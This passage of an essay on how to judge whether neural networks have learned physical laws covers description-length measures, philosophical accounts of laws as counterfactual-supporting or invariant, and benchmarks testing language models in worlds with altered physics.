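| Weights compressed for storage | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Noisy weights | 22.2 | 89.0 |
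| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The prequential code takes less than a tenth of a bit per digit, and the network behind it classifies 99.5% of new digits correctly. Evidently, a network with many parameters can still compress the data. However, the code can overstate the description length when the network is large, because a large network may predict badly while it has seen few examples. On the photographs, the best network encoded new examples in fewer bits than a plain list after 1,000 examples, but its total code became shorter than the list only after 5,000. Switching between networks during the transmission reduces the extra bits used early on.

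Prequential length depends on how quickly a network learns, which makes it relevant to laws. Suppose two networks learn to predict orbits well, one after 1,000 orbits and the other after 100,000. If each uses 5 extra bits per coordinate until then, and each orbit has 2,000 coordinates, the fast learner uses 10 million extra bits and the slow one uses 1 billion. This gap measures a difference in their inductive biases that final accuracy would not show.

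However, the count leaves out everything the two parties agreed on beforehand. If they start with a network already trained on Newtonian orbits, further Newtonian orbits take very few bits to send, and the law takes none. The initial network then plays the same role as the language with a one-letter command for playing back the recorded orbits. A low prequential length is evidence that a network has learned a law from the data only if the network did not already contain the law.

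### Bits that the network absorbed

Part of the prequential total is noise that no network could predict. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the part that remains unpredictable after training:

EDL = L_preq − n × L_test

where n is the number of training examples and L_test is the finished network's average loss on new ones. If a million noisy coordinates cost 3 million bits during training, and the finished network still needs 2.1 bits for each new coordinate, the excess description length is 900,000 bits. Anyone with a record of the loss during the first pass through the data and a test set can compute it.

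Donoway and colleagues prove that the average of this quantity is zero for random labels, and that it is never negative if no training step makes predictions worse on average. The quantity depends on the training procedure, so it is not a property of the data or of the finished network alone.

They also show that a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of cases lowers the average by only about πΔ bits per case. If comets supply 1% of the coordinates, and knowing the inverse-square law saves 5 bits on each of those, the average falls by only 0.05 bits per coordinate. The cases that distinguish Newton's law from Kepler's ellipses can therefore have almost no visible effect on the total, so it is better to count their bits separately.

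The measure may be more useful for checking whether a network already has an ability before further training. Donoway and colleagues compare training that draws out an existing ability with training that teaches a new one. Adjusting only a small set of weights gives worse results than full training once the network must absorb more than a certain number of bits per adjustable weight. That threshold is roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits for an existing ability and more than 1 bit for a new one. If a network trained on orbits absorbed very few bits while learning to predict forces, this would be some evidence that it already had the force law. But Donoway and colleagues warn that the measure does not distinguish understanding from pattern matching.

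### Flat regions and short programs

Description length can also be measured from the finished network, by how precisely its weights have to be set. Suppose a network has two weights and its excess loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with an excess loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If the excess loss is just w₁², they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and w₂ can have any value. When ε is small, the strip is much larger than the disc, so it takes fewer bits to pick out a setting inside it.

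Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the volume V of acceptable settings shrinks in general:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The number λ is the learning coefficient, m is called its multiplicity and c is a constant. For the disc λ is 1, and for the strip it is 1/2. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that there is a two-part code for n independent examples whose length exceeds that of the ideal code by

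λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly.

If a network with d weights had no redundancy, λ would be d/2. For a network the size of the one Vafa and colleagues used, trained on 10 million independent solar systems, λ log₂ n would then be about 1.3 billion bits, not far below the naive count. Real networks have a lot of redundancy, which makes λ smaller, but the formula doesn't give the value of λ.

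Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the number of levels needed for each weight with an estimate of λ. Over a large part of training, this number rose linearly with the estimate (R² = 0.98). They caution that the estimates of λ depend on the settings of the estimation method and probably differ from the true values.

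A function with a small λ is easy to specify within a given architecture, but it may not be simple in the language of physics. Some architectures may represent an ellipse over a large region of weight space and the inverse-square law over only a small one, in which case this code would rank the ellipse as simpler.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, try to remove this dependence on the architecture. They look for codes whose minimum length approaches

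min over f of K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f)

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the function f. They prove that such codes exist for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. As the transformer's resources grow, the code is at most a constant number of bits longer than the optimum. In their construction, most of the weights act as an interpreter for a simple computer, and a set of extra inputs holds the program. The interpreter has a fixed cost, and after that a longer program adds only its own length.

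They also prove the result for an objective that ordinary training methods can try to minimise. In that version the layers share their weights, so adding steps of computation does not lengthen the description. The force program has the same property, since one line of code moves a planet through any number of steps. A network with separate weights in every layer might need many copies of that line.

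To test this objective, Shaw and colleagues used the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They set one transformer's weights by hand and trained another from random weights. Both were perfect on the training data. The hand-set weights took 870 bits to describe and also gave the right answer for every longer string. The trained weights took 2.8 million bits to describe and were right for 60.4% of longer strings, where guessing would give about 50%.

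The short solution clearly scored better on the objective, but training did not find it. A long code for a trained network is therefore weak evidence about what its architecture can represent. It also does not settle whether the network computes something simple in a complicated way, because finding the shortest code for a given set of weights is itself a hard search problem.

### Whether compression implies generalisation

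The parity task is an encouraging example, in which the shorter code came with the more general rule. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, looked for a systematic connection. They measure the regret

R = L_preq − L̂

where L̂ is the number of bits that the training labels take under the finished network. Unlike excess description length, this needs no test set. Blier and Ollivier had argued informally that the prequential code must somehow contain the weights, because the receiver ends up with them. Yang and colleagues prove that the average regret is at least as large as the information that the weights carry about the labels, given the inputs.

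Many different sets of labels could have led to the same final weights. The proof requires the trained network to give the actual labels at least as high a probability as they have among all those sets. Nobody can check this condition directly for a real network. It fails if the network fits its training data badly, and it can also fail if the network memorises the labels so thoroughly that its weights reveal them.

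In experiments with 540 networks trained on photographs, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. Another measure of the information in the weights correlated at 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error rate. The relation between regret and the gap was similarly strong in 99 networks trained on a harder set of photographs, except for three that had barely learned their training data and had negative regret.

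Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee about test error, but the version for deterministic training does not rule out any level of test error. It applies to a pool of examples split at random into training and test sets, and it counts the bits needed to specify the split. A pool of four examples, with two used for training, can be split in six ways. If a network labels two of the four wrongly, there is a one in six chance that both errors fall in the test set. The guarantee excludes only outcomes with a probability below one in twelve, so it allows every test example to be wrong. The same calculation works for pools of any size. The evidence therefore comes from the correlations, which concern new photographs of the same kind as the old ones.

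Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, doubt that learning theory supports this use of simplicity. They study networks that fit their training data perfectly, noise included, and still predict well. Researchers often explain this by saying that training favours simple functions. Classical learning theory does connect simplicity with good prediction, but it concerns the simplicity of a whole class of functions, measured by how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data. By this measure, a small class of very complicated functions is simple, while the family of curves sin(αx) is not, even though it has only one parameter, α.

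Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual function. Some compression bounds apply to individual networks and can give informative guarantees, but these guarantees are tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in a code chosen beforehand. This is a substantive assumption about the problem, and Sterkenburg and colleagues think the name "Occam's razor" makes it look like a familiar principle of method.

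This seems right about photographs, where nobody knows why short descriptions should exist. Simulated orbits are a more favourable case, since the researcher who wrote the simulator knows that a short program produced them. But she knows only that the program is short in her programming language. The inverse-square law may not be short in the code she uses for the network, and a network with a short code may have learned some other short rule.

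### A reference program for the law

A stricter test is to write a program that encodes the known law and compare its code length with the network's. Both must receive the same inputs and predict the same quantities to the same precision. If the network receives only rounded positions, the law program must also estimate the planet's velocity from rounded positions. The comparison should also include the ellipse program and the rule of repeated displacements, because they show how much code length can be saved without the law.

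For example, 1,000 new orbits with 2 million coordinates and the same measurement errors as in the earlier orbit example take 25.5 million bits to store in a plain table. Predicting that each displacement repeats the last one reduces this to about 8.0 million. With the law's predictions, only the measurement errors need to be encoded, which takes 4.1 million bits. A network that needs 2.10 bits per coordinate takes 4.2 million. The network therefore achieves about 97% of the law's saving over the displacement rule, which is more informative than saying that it compresses the table sixfold.

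These totals leave out the predictors themselves. No general-purpose network will come close to the force program's 700 bits, and it would be unreasonable to demand this, since a network with random initial weights has to learn even what a coordinate is. One can look instead at how the difference

L_network − L_law

changes as the data grow. If the network has captured the law, learning has a one-off cost and the difference should level off. If it has a patchwork of local rules, each new kind of orbit adds to the difference. On a diet of ellipses, a network that had learned only ellipses would level off as well, so the new data must include comets, moons and falling stones.

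In practice the difference will never level off completely. An excess of only 0.05 bits per coordinate adds up to a billion bits over 20 billion coordinates. As with the accuracy test, a researcher has to decide in advance how large an excess to tolerate.

### Replacing the weights with a formula

Another comparison concerns the network's own outputs, whether or not they are correct. If a formula really describes what a network does, it should reproduce those outputs more cheaply than the weights do. Let W be the number of bits in the weights, L(g) the length of the formula g, and r the average number of bits needed to correct the formula for each output. For N outputs, the formula is cheaper if

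L(g) + N r < W

With W at 1.7 billion bits, this test is far too easy to pass on small samples. Even a plain table at 12.8 bits per output is shorter than the weights for up to 136 million outputs, and a formula that needs 2 bits of correction per output is shorter for up to about 870 million. If a better code reduced the weights to 0.1 bits each, the same formula would stop being shorter after about 5.5 million outputs. Only a formula that needs almost no corrections stays shorter for any number of outputs, so the test should use as many outputs as possible and the shortest known code for the weights.

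The outputs must also come from cases that were not used to find the formula. Vafa and colleagues found a separate formula for each sample of solar systems. Such a list of formulas is no better than a patchwork, because it gets longer with every added sample.

Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, built a network that produces something like the formula itself. From observations made before and after a change, it infers a sequence of learned operations that turns the first into the second. It chooses the sequence's length by multiplying the error by a factor greater than 1 for each additional operation and taking the smallest result. With a factor of 1.1, it chooses three operations with an error of 0.05 over five with an error of 0.045. Baek and colleagues then apply the sequence to a different starting observation that underwent the same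 change, which reveals whether the sequence merely encodes the first pair.

This transfer test would also be a good check on formulas extracted from an orbit network. The number of operations is a less reliable guide to simplicity, because a neural network computes each operation. A single operation could contain an entire table of orbits, so a comparison with Newton's law would have to count the weights that carry out each operation.

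## Laws as truths that would still hold if things were otherwise

Accuracy and description length both concern cases that occur, but many philosophers think the difference between laws and accidents shows up in cases that don't. They usually say that laws support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in such cases, and that accidents do not. For example, an attempt to build the mile-wide uranium sphere would have failed, whereas an attempt to build a gold one might have succeeded with enough gold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the modern interest in laws to work on counterfactuals by Roderick Chisholm in 1946 and Nelson Goodman in 1947.

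In *A Modest Proposal*, Tim Maudlin notes that saying a law "supports" counterfactuals can mean either that anyone who accepts the law will also accept certain counterfactuals, or that the law makes those counterfactuals true. One can test a network for something like the first by giving it a counterfactual case and looking at its output.

Goodman found it hard to explain how laws support counterfactuals. Lange (2009) retells Goodman's example of a match in *Laws and Lawmakers*. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems to follow from the laws of chemistry together with the facts that the match was dry and had oxygen around it. But it is also a fact that the match did not light. Someone who keeps that fact instead of the fact that the match was dry can conclude that the match would have been wet. To rule this out, one has to keep only the facts that would still have held if the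 match had been struck, and identifying those facts relies on another counterfactual.

### Nearest worlds

David Lewis gave the best-known answer. On his view, "if p had been true, q would have been true" is true if, among the possible worlds where p holds, q holds in those most like ours. Which likenesses matter depends partly on the conversation. As Lange explains, whether Julius Caesar would have used the atomic bomb or catapults if he had commanded in the Korean War depends on whether one is discussing his temperament or his knowledge of weapons.

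Lewis thought that, for most purposes, the nearest worlds avoid large violations of our laws and match our history exactly for as long as possible. Suppose Mars had been moving faster this morning. If our laws are deterministic and hold without exception, the past would have to differ at every earlier time. Lewis preferred a world with the same past until shortly before this morning, when a small violation of our laws, a "miracle", speeds Mars up. After that, our laws hold again. A researcher does much the same when she pauses a simulation, changes a planet's velocity and resumes it.

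This ranking relies on the laws, so using it to define them would be circular. Lewis avoids this problem by first identifying the laws as the best summary of what happens. But someone who defines laws as the truths that would still hold if things were otherwise cannot use the laws to work out what would have happened. Lewis's miracle also implies that, strictly speaking, one of our laws would have been false if Mars had been moving faster, which such a definition denies.

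### Stable sets

Lange starts from the principle that a truth is a law if and only if it would still have held under every supposition logically consistent with the laws. He accepts this principle but finds it uninformative, since one must already know the laws to apply it. The choice of suppositions also looks arbitrary. One could just as well choose those consistent with George Washington's having been the first US president, and some truths would hold under all of those too.

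His solution is to let each set of truths determine its own range of suppositions. Let Γ be a nonempty set of truths that includes all their logical consequences. Neither the truths nor the suppositions may concern what is or isn't a law, which is why Lange calls the condition "sub-nomic" stability. Γ is stable if, for every member m and any suppositions p, q, r and so on that are each consistent with Γ, all of the following are false in every conversational context:

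p ◇→ ¬m
q ◇→ (p ◇→ ¬m)
r ◇→ (q ◇→ (p ◇→ ¬m))

and so on for longer chains. Here "p ◇→ ¬m" means that if p had been true, m might have been false. The chains cover suppositions within suppositions, such as what would have happened if Mars had been moving faster and a comet had then struck it.

The set consisting of "all gold cubes are smaller than a cubic mile" and its consequences is unstable. The supposition that Bill Gates wanted a bigger gold cube is consistent with the set, but if he had wanted one, there might have been one. We could try to make the set stable by adding the truth that Gates never wants such a cube, which makes the supposition inconsistent with the set. But if Melinda Gates, then his wife, had wanted one, he might have wanted one too, so we have to add that she never does. Each addition leaves another supposition to rule out, and Lange argues that this continues until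 the set contains every truth. That set may be stable, but only trivially, because no false supposition is consistent with it.

The same reasoning handles the fact that the planets all orbit in nearly the same plane, which caused trouble for Lewis. If a star had passed close to the Sun long ago, the planets might now orbit at all angles, although gravity would have worked as it does. A set that combines Newton's law of gravitation with the statement about the plane is therefore not stable, however short and informative that statement is, but Newton's law can belong to a stable set without it.

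Lange's definition avoids the circle because it never mentions laws. One might object that people decide whether there could have been a giant gold cube by asking whether a law forbids it. Lange replies that we may use beliefs about laws to reach beliefs about counterfactuals, and the other way round, without defining either in terms of the other. He also proposes that facts about what would have happened are basic, and that they make the laws laws. This keeps the account free of circularity, but it has the serious drawback of leaving unexplained the facts that Goodman and Lewis were trying to explain.

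### The Humean reply

Followers of Lewis have to explain why a summary of what happens should be any guide to what would have happened. They can answer partly by appealing to a convention about the word "would", according to which people hold the best system fixed and vary the rest. They can add that this convention is useful, for example to an engineer who compares ten designs and builds one. She makes nine forecasts about things that never happen, and she needs rules that work for all ten designs. In the dissertation *The Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature* (2018), Dorst tries to explain why creatures like us want to discover laws. The best system as Dorst describes it has to work for many starting conditions, so it is well suited to forecasts like the engineer's.

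The reply works less well for worlds that contain very little. Imagine a universe with a single particle moving at one metre per second. This could be a Newtonian world in which nothing disturbs the particle. Or it could be a law there that everything moves at one metre per second, in which case the particle would have kept its speed even if other bodies had hit it. The two descriptions agree on everything that happens. If our own world were Newtonian, it seems that Newton's laws would still have held if there had been only one particle, and that a collision would then have changed its speed. But the best summary of a one-particle world presumably would not mention forces.

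A Humean can answer that we should apply our own laws throughout, even when one supposition is nested inside another. That gives the right result about collisions, but it makes the answer depend on which world the asker is in. Helen Beebee has objected that such examples persuade only people who already think of laws as governing events. John Roberts argues that the meaning of "is a law" depends on context, so the two descriptions of the lone particle describe the same world relative to two different theories.

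Tooley's example, in which there are ten kinds of particle and two of them, X and Y, never meet, raises the same problem. On Lange's view there is a fact about what would happen if they met, and it can differ between two worlds with identical histories. In a simulated version, the researcher can find out by placing an X next to a Y and running the program, because the code covers this case even if no recorded run does. It would still be unfair to fail a network for getting the case wrong if the other 54 interactions give no clue to it, but sometimes they do. If all 54 forces are proportional to the product of the two particles' charges, the ten charges account for every observed force and also imply the 55th. A network that gets the 55th force wrong has then probably learned 54 separate rules.

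### Three grades of supposition

To turn the account into a test, a researcher supposes that something had been different, uses the simulator to find what would have happened, and compares that with the network's prediction. She can choose among three grades of supposition.

- Unrealised initial conditions. The law and the Sun stay as they are, but the planet starts somewhere else or at another speed.
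- Changed parameters. The law stays the same, but the Sun is twice as heavy.
- Changed laws, or counterlegals. Attraction falls off as the cube of the distance, say, or force produces velocity instead of acceleration.

On Lange's account, a network that has learned a law must also succeed with initial conditions that never actually occur. He compares the laws to a control panel whose knobs set a system's starting state and can be turned to any setting the laws allow.

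Changed parameters are less straightforward, because a parameter may or may not be part of the law. The Sun's mass is an accidental fact, so Newton's law would still have held if the Sun had been heavier, and a network that has learned the law should predict the orbits correctly in that case. The constant G is part of the law, so supposing it doubled is a counterlegal. For a light planet and a fixed Sun, however, only the product GM affects the orbit, so doubling either one gives the same path. With several planets the two changes have different effects, because only doubling G also doubles the planets' pull on each other. A researcher therefore has to state which parameter she has changed, since the orbit alone may not reveal whether the account requires the network to pass.

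A network can also pass many tests with unrealised initial conditions without having learned a law. Lange's example of a resilient accident is the rule relating how far he presses his car's accelerator to the car's acceleration on a dry, flat road. The rule holds however far he presses the pedal, but would fail with another engine. Similarly, the rule for planets with our Sun's mass built in holds wherever a planet starts, but would fail for a star of different mass. In *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, Lange denies that laws and accidents lie on a continuum of resilience. A network's score on such tests is a matter of degree, however, and a very resilient accident can produce a high score.

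Stability does not require laws to hold under counterlegals. A set containing the law of gravitation need not hold under the supposition that attraction follows an inverse cube, because that supposition contradicts the law. An accidental truth can even hold under a supposition that makes a law false. If copper had been an insulator, the copper wires on a table would have been useless for carrying current. The law that copper conducts is false on that supposition, but the wires are still copper.

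### A kick and a heavier Sun

The ellipse program and the force program give opposite results on two of these tests. In the earlier example, the planet moves on a circle of radius 1, with GM equal to 1 and a time step of 0.2. If a forward kick at the point (1, 0) raises its speed from 1 to 1.2, the planet is at (0.98015, 0.23842) one step later.

The force program works from the last two positions, and at first one of them dates from before the kick. It returns (0.97993, 0.19867), the same answer as without a kick, which is wrong by 0.04. One step later, both positions lie on the new path, which starts at the point of the kick, and the error falls to about 0.0003.

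The ellipse program fits one curve to all the positions it has, so after the kick it mixes the old orbit with the new. With 36 points on each orbit, ten degrees apart, a least-squares fit of 1/r places the new orbit's farthest point 1.44 from the Sun, but the planet travels out to 2.57. If the program were given the time of the kick, it could discard the earlier positions and would be right again after three exact new ones.

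If the planet is left alone and the Sun is instead twice as heavy from the start, a circular orbit at radius 1 has a speed of 1.414. The ellipse program still predicts correctly, because it fits a circle and gets the faster speed from the recorded positions. The force program still has the old mass in its code, so each of its predictions is wrong by about 0.04 even when it receives the true last two positions. Its errors are much larger when it has to continue from its own predictions. With the old mass, 1.414 is the escape speed at radius 1, and the straight-line distance between the last two positions implies a speed just below that. The program therefore predicts a very long ellipse that takes the planet to more than 50 times its true distance from the Sun.

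A version of the force program that works out the mass from three past positions does better than either.

| What is supposed | Ellipse program | Force program, mass fixed | Force program, mass inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kick to the planet | Mixes two orbits | Right once both positions follow the kick | Right once all three positions follow the kick |
| A Sun twice as heavy from the start | Right | Wrong | Right |
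| A Sun that doubles in mass midway | Mixes two orbits | Wrong | Right once all three positions follow the change |
| Inverse-cube attraction | Wrong on most orbits | Wrong on most orbits | Wrong on most orbits |

Both force programs contain Newton's law and differ only in where they get the mass. A wrong answer about a heavier Sun therefore does not by itself show that a network lacks the law, since the network may have the law but no input indicating that the mass has changed. A right answer does not show that the network has the law either, because the ellipse program answers correctly about the heavier Sun without any law of force. The verdict depends on what is supposed to have changed and on what the network receives as input, so a fair test has to specify both. The kick is an example of what James Woodward calls an intervention, a kind of change on which he bases a different account.

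*MultiEcho* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports changed-parameter tests on seven configurations of five released models that encode or predict video. The tests varied 24 physical quantities, including the stiffness of a spring and the rate at which heat spreads, in nine simulated scenes. The models could get the new value only from the 16 frames they watched. One model, LeWM, encoded scenes with different heat rates in such an orderly way that a fitted function predicted the differences with an R² of 0.975. Yet its errors about the effect of changing the rate were about as large as the effect itself. In the terms of the toy example, its encoding reflected the change, but it did not apply the right rule. LeWM had trained on a simulated robot arm, so it had little opportunity to learn how heat spreads. The result is therefore better evidence that an orderly response can be physically wrong than that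 the model failed to learn a law from its data.

### Language models in altered worlds

Large language models are trained on many physics texts, so their correct answers about ordinary motion may come from memory. Researchers therefore test them under laws that are false in our world. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used three invented or historical worlds. In one, force is proportional to velocity (F = mv), so a steady push gives a steady speed and a body stops as soon as the push ends. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier bodies fall faster and smoke rises to its natural place. In the third, "Decay World", every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second, including the swing of a spring, the temperature of a cup and the radius of an orbit.

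The models received ten to twelve observations in everyday language and a list of forbidden words, such as "acceleration" and "energy", but never the rules themselves. In four stages, each model had to find rules that explained the observations, restate them precisely, predict new cases and review its own work. Each stage ran in a fresh session that received only the text of earlier answers. To pass, a trial had to succeed at the first three stages, and in the F = mv and Aristotelian worlds its rules also had to be well organised. Two language models judged the answers, and a human settled their disagreements.

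| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The scoring is strict. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five F = mv trials but failed three of them because its rules were redundant or disorganised. Nine of the 15 trials would have passed if redundancy and disorganisation had not counted against them. A model also failed if it used a forbidden word, even if only to deny that the concept applied. With five trials per model, the differences between models mean little.

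The errors are more informative than the totals. In four of its five F = mv trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred F = ma from observations that contradict it. In Decay World, the models got 37 of 60 numerical predictions right. The other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size, most often because the model treated energy as the quantity that decays. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if energy fell by 1% per second, a 10-centimetre swing would shrink to about 6 centimetres in 100 seconds. In Decay World it shrinks to 3.7 centimetres, as one of the observations stated. The score of zero exaggerates the failure, because a trial counted as correct only if all four numerical predictions were right. If each prediction independently had a 62% chance of being right, all four would be right in only about one trial in seven.

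In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) altered 12 known laws, for instance by changing an exponent, to produce 108 new ones. A language model experiments on each law by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs, then has to state the hidden equation. Each law appears alone and inside two larger systems whose other equations the model knows, which makes 324 tasks. GPT-5 recovered the right form in 75.9% of them, with 90.3% on the easiest tasks and 40.3% on the hardest. On the hardest tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.7% and the other nine models scored below 6%. Even slight noise in the outputs made a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, noticeably less accurate. These 2025 scores do not show what current models can do. In November 2026, *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* used the same benchmark with newer models.

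NewtonBench mainly scores the equation. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) scores forecasts of what will happen under interventions that the model has not tried, and *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), which uses simulated bodies with unfamiliar force laws, scores both predicted paths and explanations. The choice matters because the two kinds of score can conflict. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), GPT-5.5 fitted a record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere better than the reference solution, although it had found only the trend. On a law for how glass bends light of different colours, it recovered the whole formula but predicted less accurately than the reference. If laws are identified by what would have happened in other circumstances, it is better to score the forecasts, provided they cover enough cases that did not occur.

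### Whether failing a counterlegal shows ignorance

If a model uses F = ma when asked about a world where F = mv, its mistake is, if anything, evidence that it has learned the actual law, or at least has a strong habit of using it. The force program is wrong about inverse-cube attraction because its code contains the inverse square. The same goes for a network that keeps predicting attraction after a researcher has reversed gravity. Such failures show that the model cannot set the law aside, which is a different ability from knowing the law and a useful one for a scientist.

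Passing a counterlegal test does not prove that a model knows the actual law either. A model that recovers an altered equation in NewtonBench has learned that equation from experiments. Within the altered world this is ordinary discovery, which someone who had never heard of Newton could do. A control condition helps to distinguish knowing the actual law from discovering an altered one. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a room with normal physics alongside 14 scenes that each change one law. If a model does well in the normal room and badly in an altered one, a lack of ordinary physics does not explain the failure.

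Some counterlegals do bear on what Lange's account requires, because he thinks the laws have layers. In classical physics, energy and momentum would perhaps still have been conserved if the forces had been different. The conservation laws would then form a stable set inside the larger set that also includes the force laws. The review of Lange's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives his proof that stable sets must nest. Suppose that S and T are both stable and that each could hold without the other. Let A be the claim that exactly one of them holds. A is consistent with S, so if A had been true, S would still have held and T would have failed. A is also consistent with T, so by the same reasoning T would have held and S would have failed. These conclusions contradict each other, so one set must contain the other.

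If that is correct, a network that has learned the conservation laws as laws should make predictions that obey them even under a force it was not trained on. For a single planet, the relevant law is the conservation of angular momentum, which amounts to Kepler's rule of equal areas and holds for any force directed at the Sun. Both toy programs pass this test in an inverse-cube world, although they get the positions wrong. The ellipse program has the equal-area rule written into it. The force program changes the planet's motion only along the line to the Sun, which leaves the area swept in each step unchanged, whatever the strength of the force.

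## Laws as what stays the same under change

Physicists call a law invariant under rotation if it favours no direction, as is true of both inverse-square and inverse-cube attraction to the Sun. Philosophers of science also call a relation invariant if it still holds when someone interferes with the things it relates, as Hooke's law does when a person pulls on a spring. The two kinds of invariance lead to different tests, because rotating the whole solar system changes none of the distances within it, while pulling a spring changes both its length and its force and preserves only the relation between them.

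### Interventions

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a generalisation invariant if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the variables it mentions. He thinks a generalisation must be invariant to explain anything, but need not be a law.

An intervention is an idealised experiment. Woodward's example is a barometer whose reading falls before storms, because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. To test whether the reading itself causes storms, an intervention must be entirely responsible for a change in the reading, and the generalisation under test must predict that this change makes a difference to storms. The intervention must affect storms, if at all, only through the reading, and it must not be correlated with their other causes. Lowering the air pressure over the whole region would not qualify, because pressure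 affects storms independently of the reading. Woodward suggests choosing a high or low reading at random, moving the dial there and nailing it in place. Storms would then come and go regardless of the dial, so the link between reading and storm is not invariant.

This definition uses causal language, so it cannot explain causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts that but denies that the definition is viciously circular. To test whether the reading causes storms, one needs to know about other causal relations, such as whether the nail affects the weather, but not the one being tested.

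Hooke's law says that a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far it is stretched:

F = −kx

Suppose a spring has a stiffness of 50 newtons per metre and deforms permanently if stretched by more than 0.3 metres. It pulls back with 5 newtons when stretched by 0.1 metres, and with 10 newtons at 0.2 metres. At 0.4 metres Hooke's law gives 20 newtons, but the spring has deformed permanently and the real force is different. If the spring breaks, the force is zero. For Woodward, Hooke's law is invariant for stretches up to 0.3 metres and explains the spring's pull within that range.

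A regularity theorist would have to call the formula false or restrict it to stretches below 0.3 metres. Woodward thinks such restrictions don't improve the explanation, because they don't tell us what the force would be beyond the limit. He also points out that physicists used Maxwell's equations in explanations long before they knew where the equations break down, so they can't have been relying on a version that listed the exceptions.

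Invariance comes in degrees. Woodward takes an example much like Lange's accelerator pedal from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, but he does not dismiss it as an accident. A driver can use the link between pedal and speed to control the car, so the link explains the speed, but only shallowly, because a hill, a headwind or a change to the engine disrupts it. The engineering principles behind the car hold through all those changes. "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket are dimes", by contrast, has no range of invariance, since putting a penny in his pocket doesn't turn it into a dime. Many generalisations lie between the dimes and Newton's law, and Woodward thinks it is more informative to state which changes they survive than to sort them into laws and accidents. He keeps the word "law" for physics and chemistry and finds it of little use elsewhere. Woodward (2018), in *Laws*, applies the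 same idea to laws themselves, treating them as generalisations that remain stable under various sorts of change.

Kepler's third law for the Sun's planets is also invariant in this sense. It would still hold if a planet moved to a wider orbit, but not if the Sun's mass doubled, because the law's constant depends on that mass. Newton's law of gravitation would hold under both changes, so it is invariant under a wider range of changes.

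Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (July 2026) also make the difference between laws and other generalisations a matter of degree. In *From Observation to Insight*, they treat laws as mechanisms with "exceptionally broad explanatory scope", where a mechanism is a set of entities together with a function for how they change. They want networks built around reusable mechanisms, because they doubt that training for prediction alone produces them. Woodward would distinguish scope from invariance. Scope depends on how many systems a generalisation covers, whereas invariance depends on which changes it would still hold under. If the universe contained only one spring with a stiffness of 50, Hooke's law for that spring would have hardly any scope, but it would hold over the same range of stretching as if there were many such springs. A network component that predicts the motion of both moons and comets has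 shown scope, but to show invariance it would also have to predict correctly how a moon would move after being pushed.

### One relation across environments

Invariant causal prediction, a statistical method that Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, is based on the same idea. It compares data from several environments to find the direct causes of a quantity.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a planet's acceleration depends on its distance r from the Sun or on its speed v. On a circular orbit, in units where GM is 1, v² equals 1/r. The acceleration therefore equals both 1/r² and v⁴, and data from circular orbits fit both formulas equally well. In a second environment, a kick has changed the planets' speeds. A planet at radius 1 whose speed rises from 1 to 1.2 still accelerates at 1, but v⁴ is now 2.07, so only the formula based on distance holds in both environments.

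In general, the method tries every subset of the candidate variables and keeps the subsets whose relation to the target is the same in every environment. It then returns the variables that all the surviving subsets share. Here the survivors are distance alone and distance together with speed, so it returns distance. (The empty subset also has to fail, which it does if the accelerations are distributed differently in the two environments.)

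*Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) gives a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, every variable returned is a direct cause of the target, where α is an error rate the researcher chooses. This assumes that the environments do not alter the mechanism that produces the target. A heavier star would violate the assumption unless the star's mass were among the candidate variables. The method can still miss causes, and it may return nothing if the environments barely differ.

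Ten years on, the method is influential but hard to apply at scale, because it searches all subsets of the candidate variables. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, and forty have about a trillion. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) reports that existing methods for learning invariant relations all rely on some form of exhaustive search, and it examines whether the problem is hard in principle. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) reports that the original method and a 2022 alternative that avoids searching all the subsets can both fail to detect causes in samples of moderate size.

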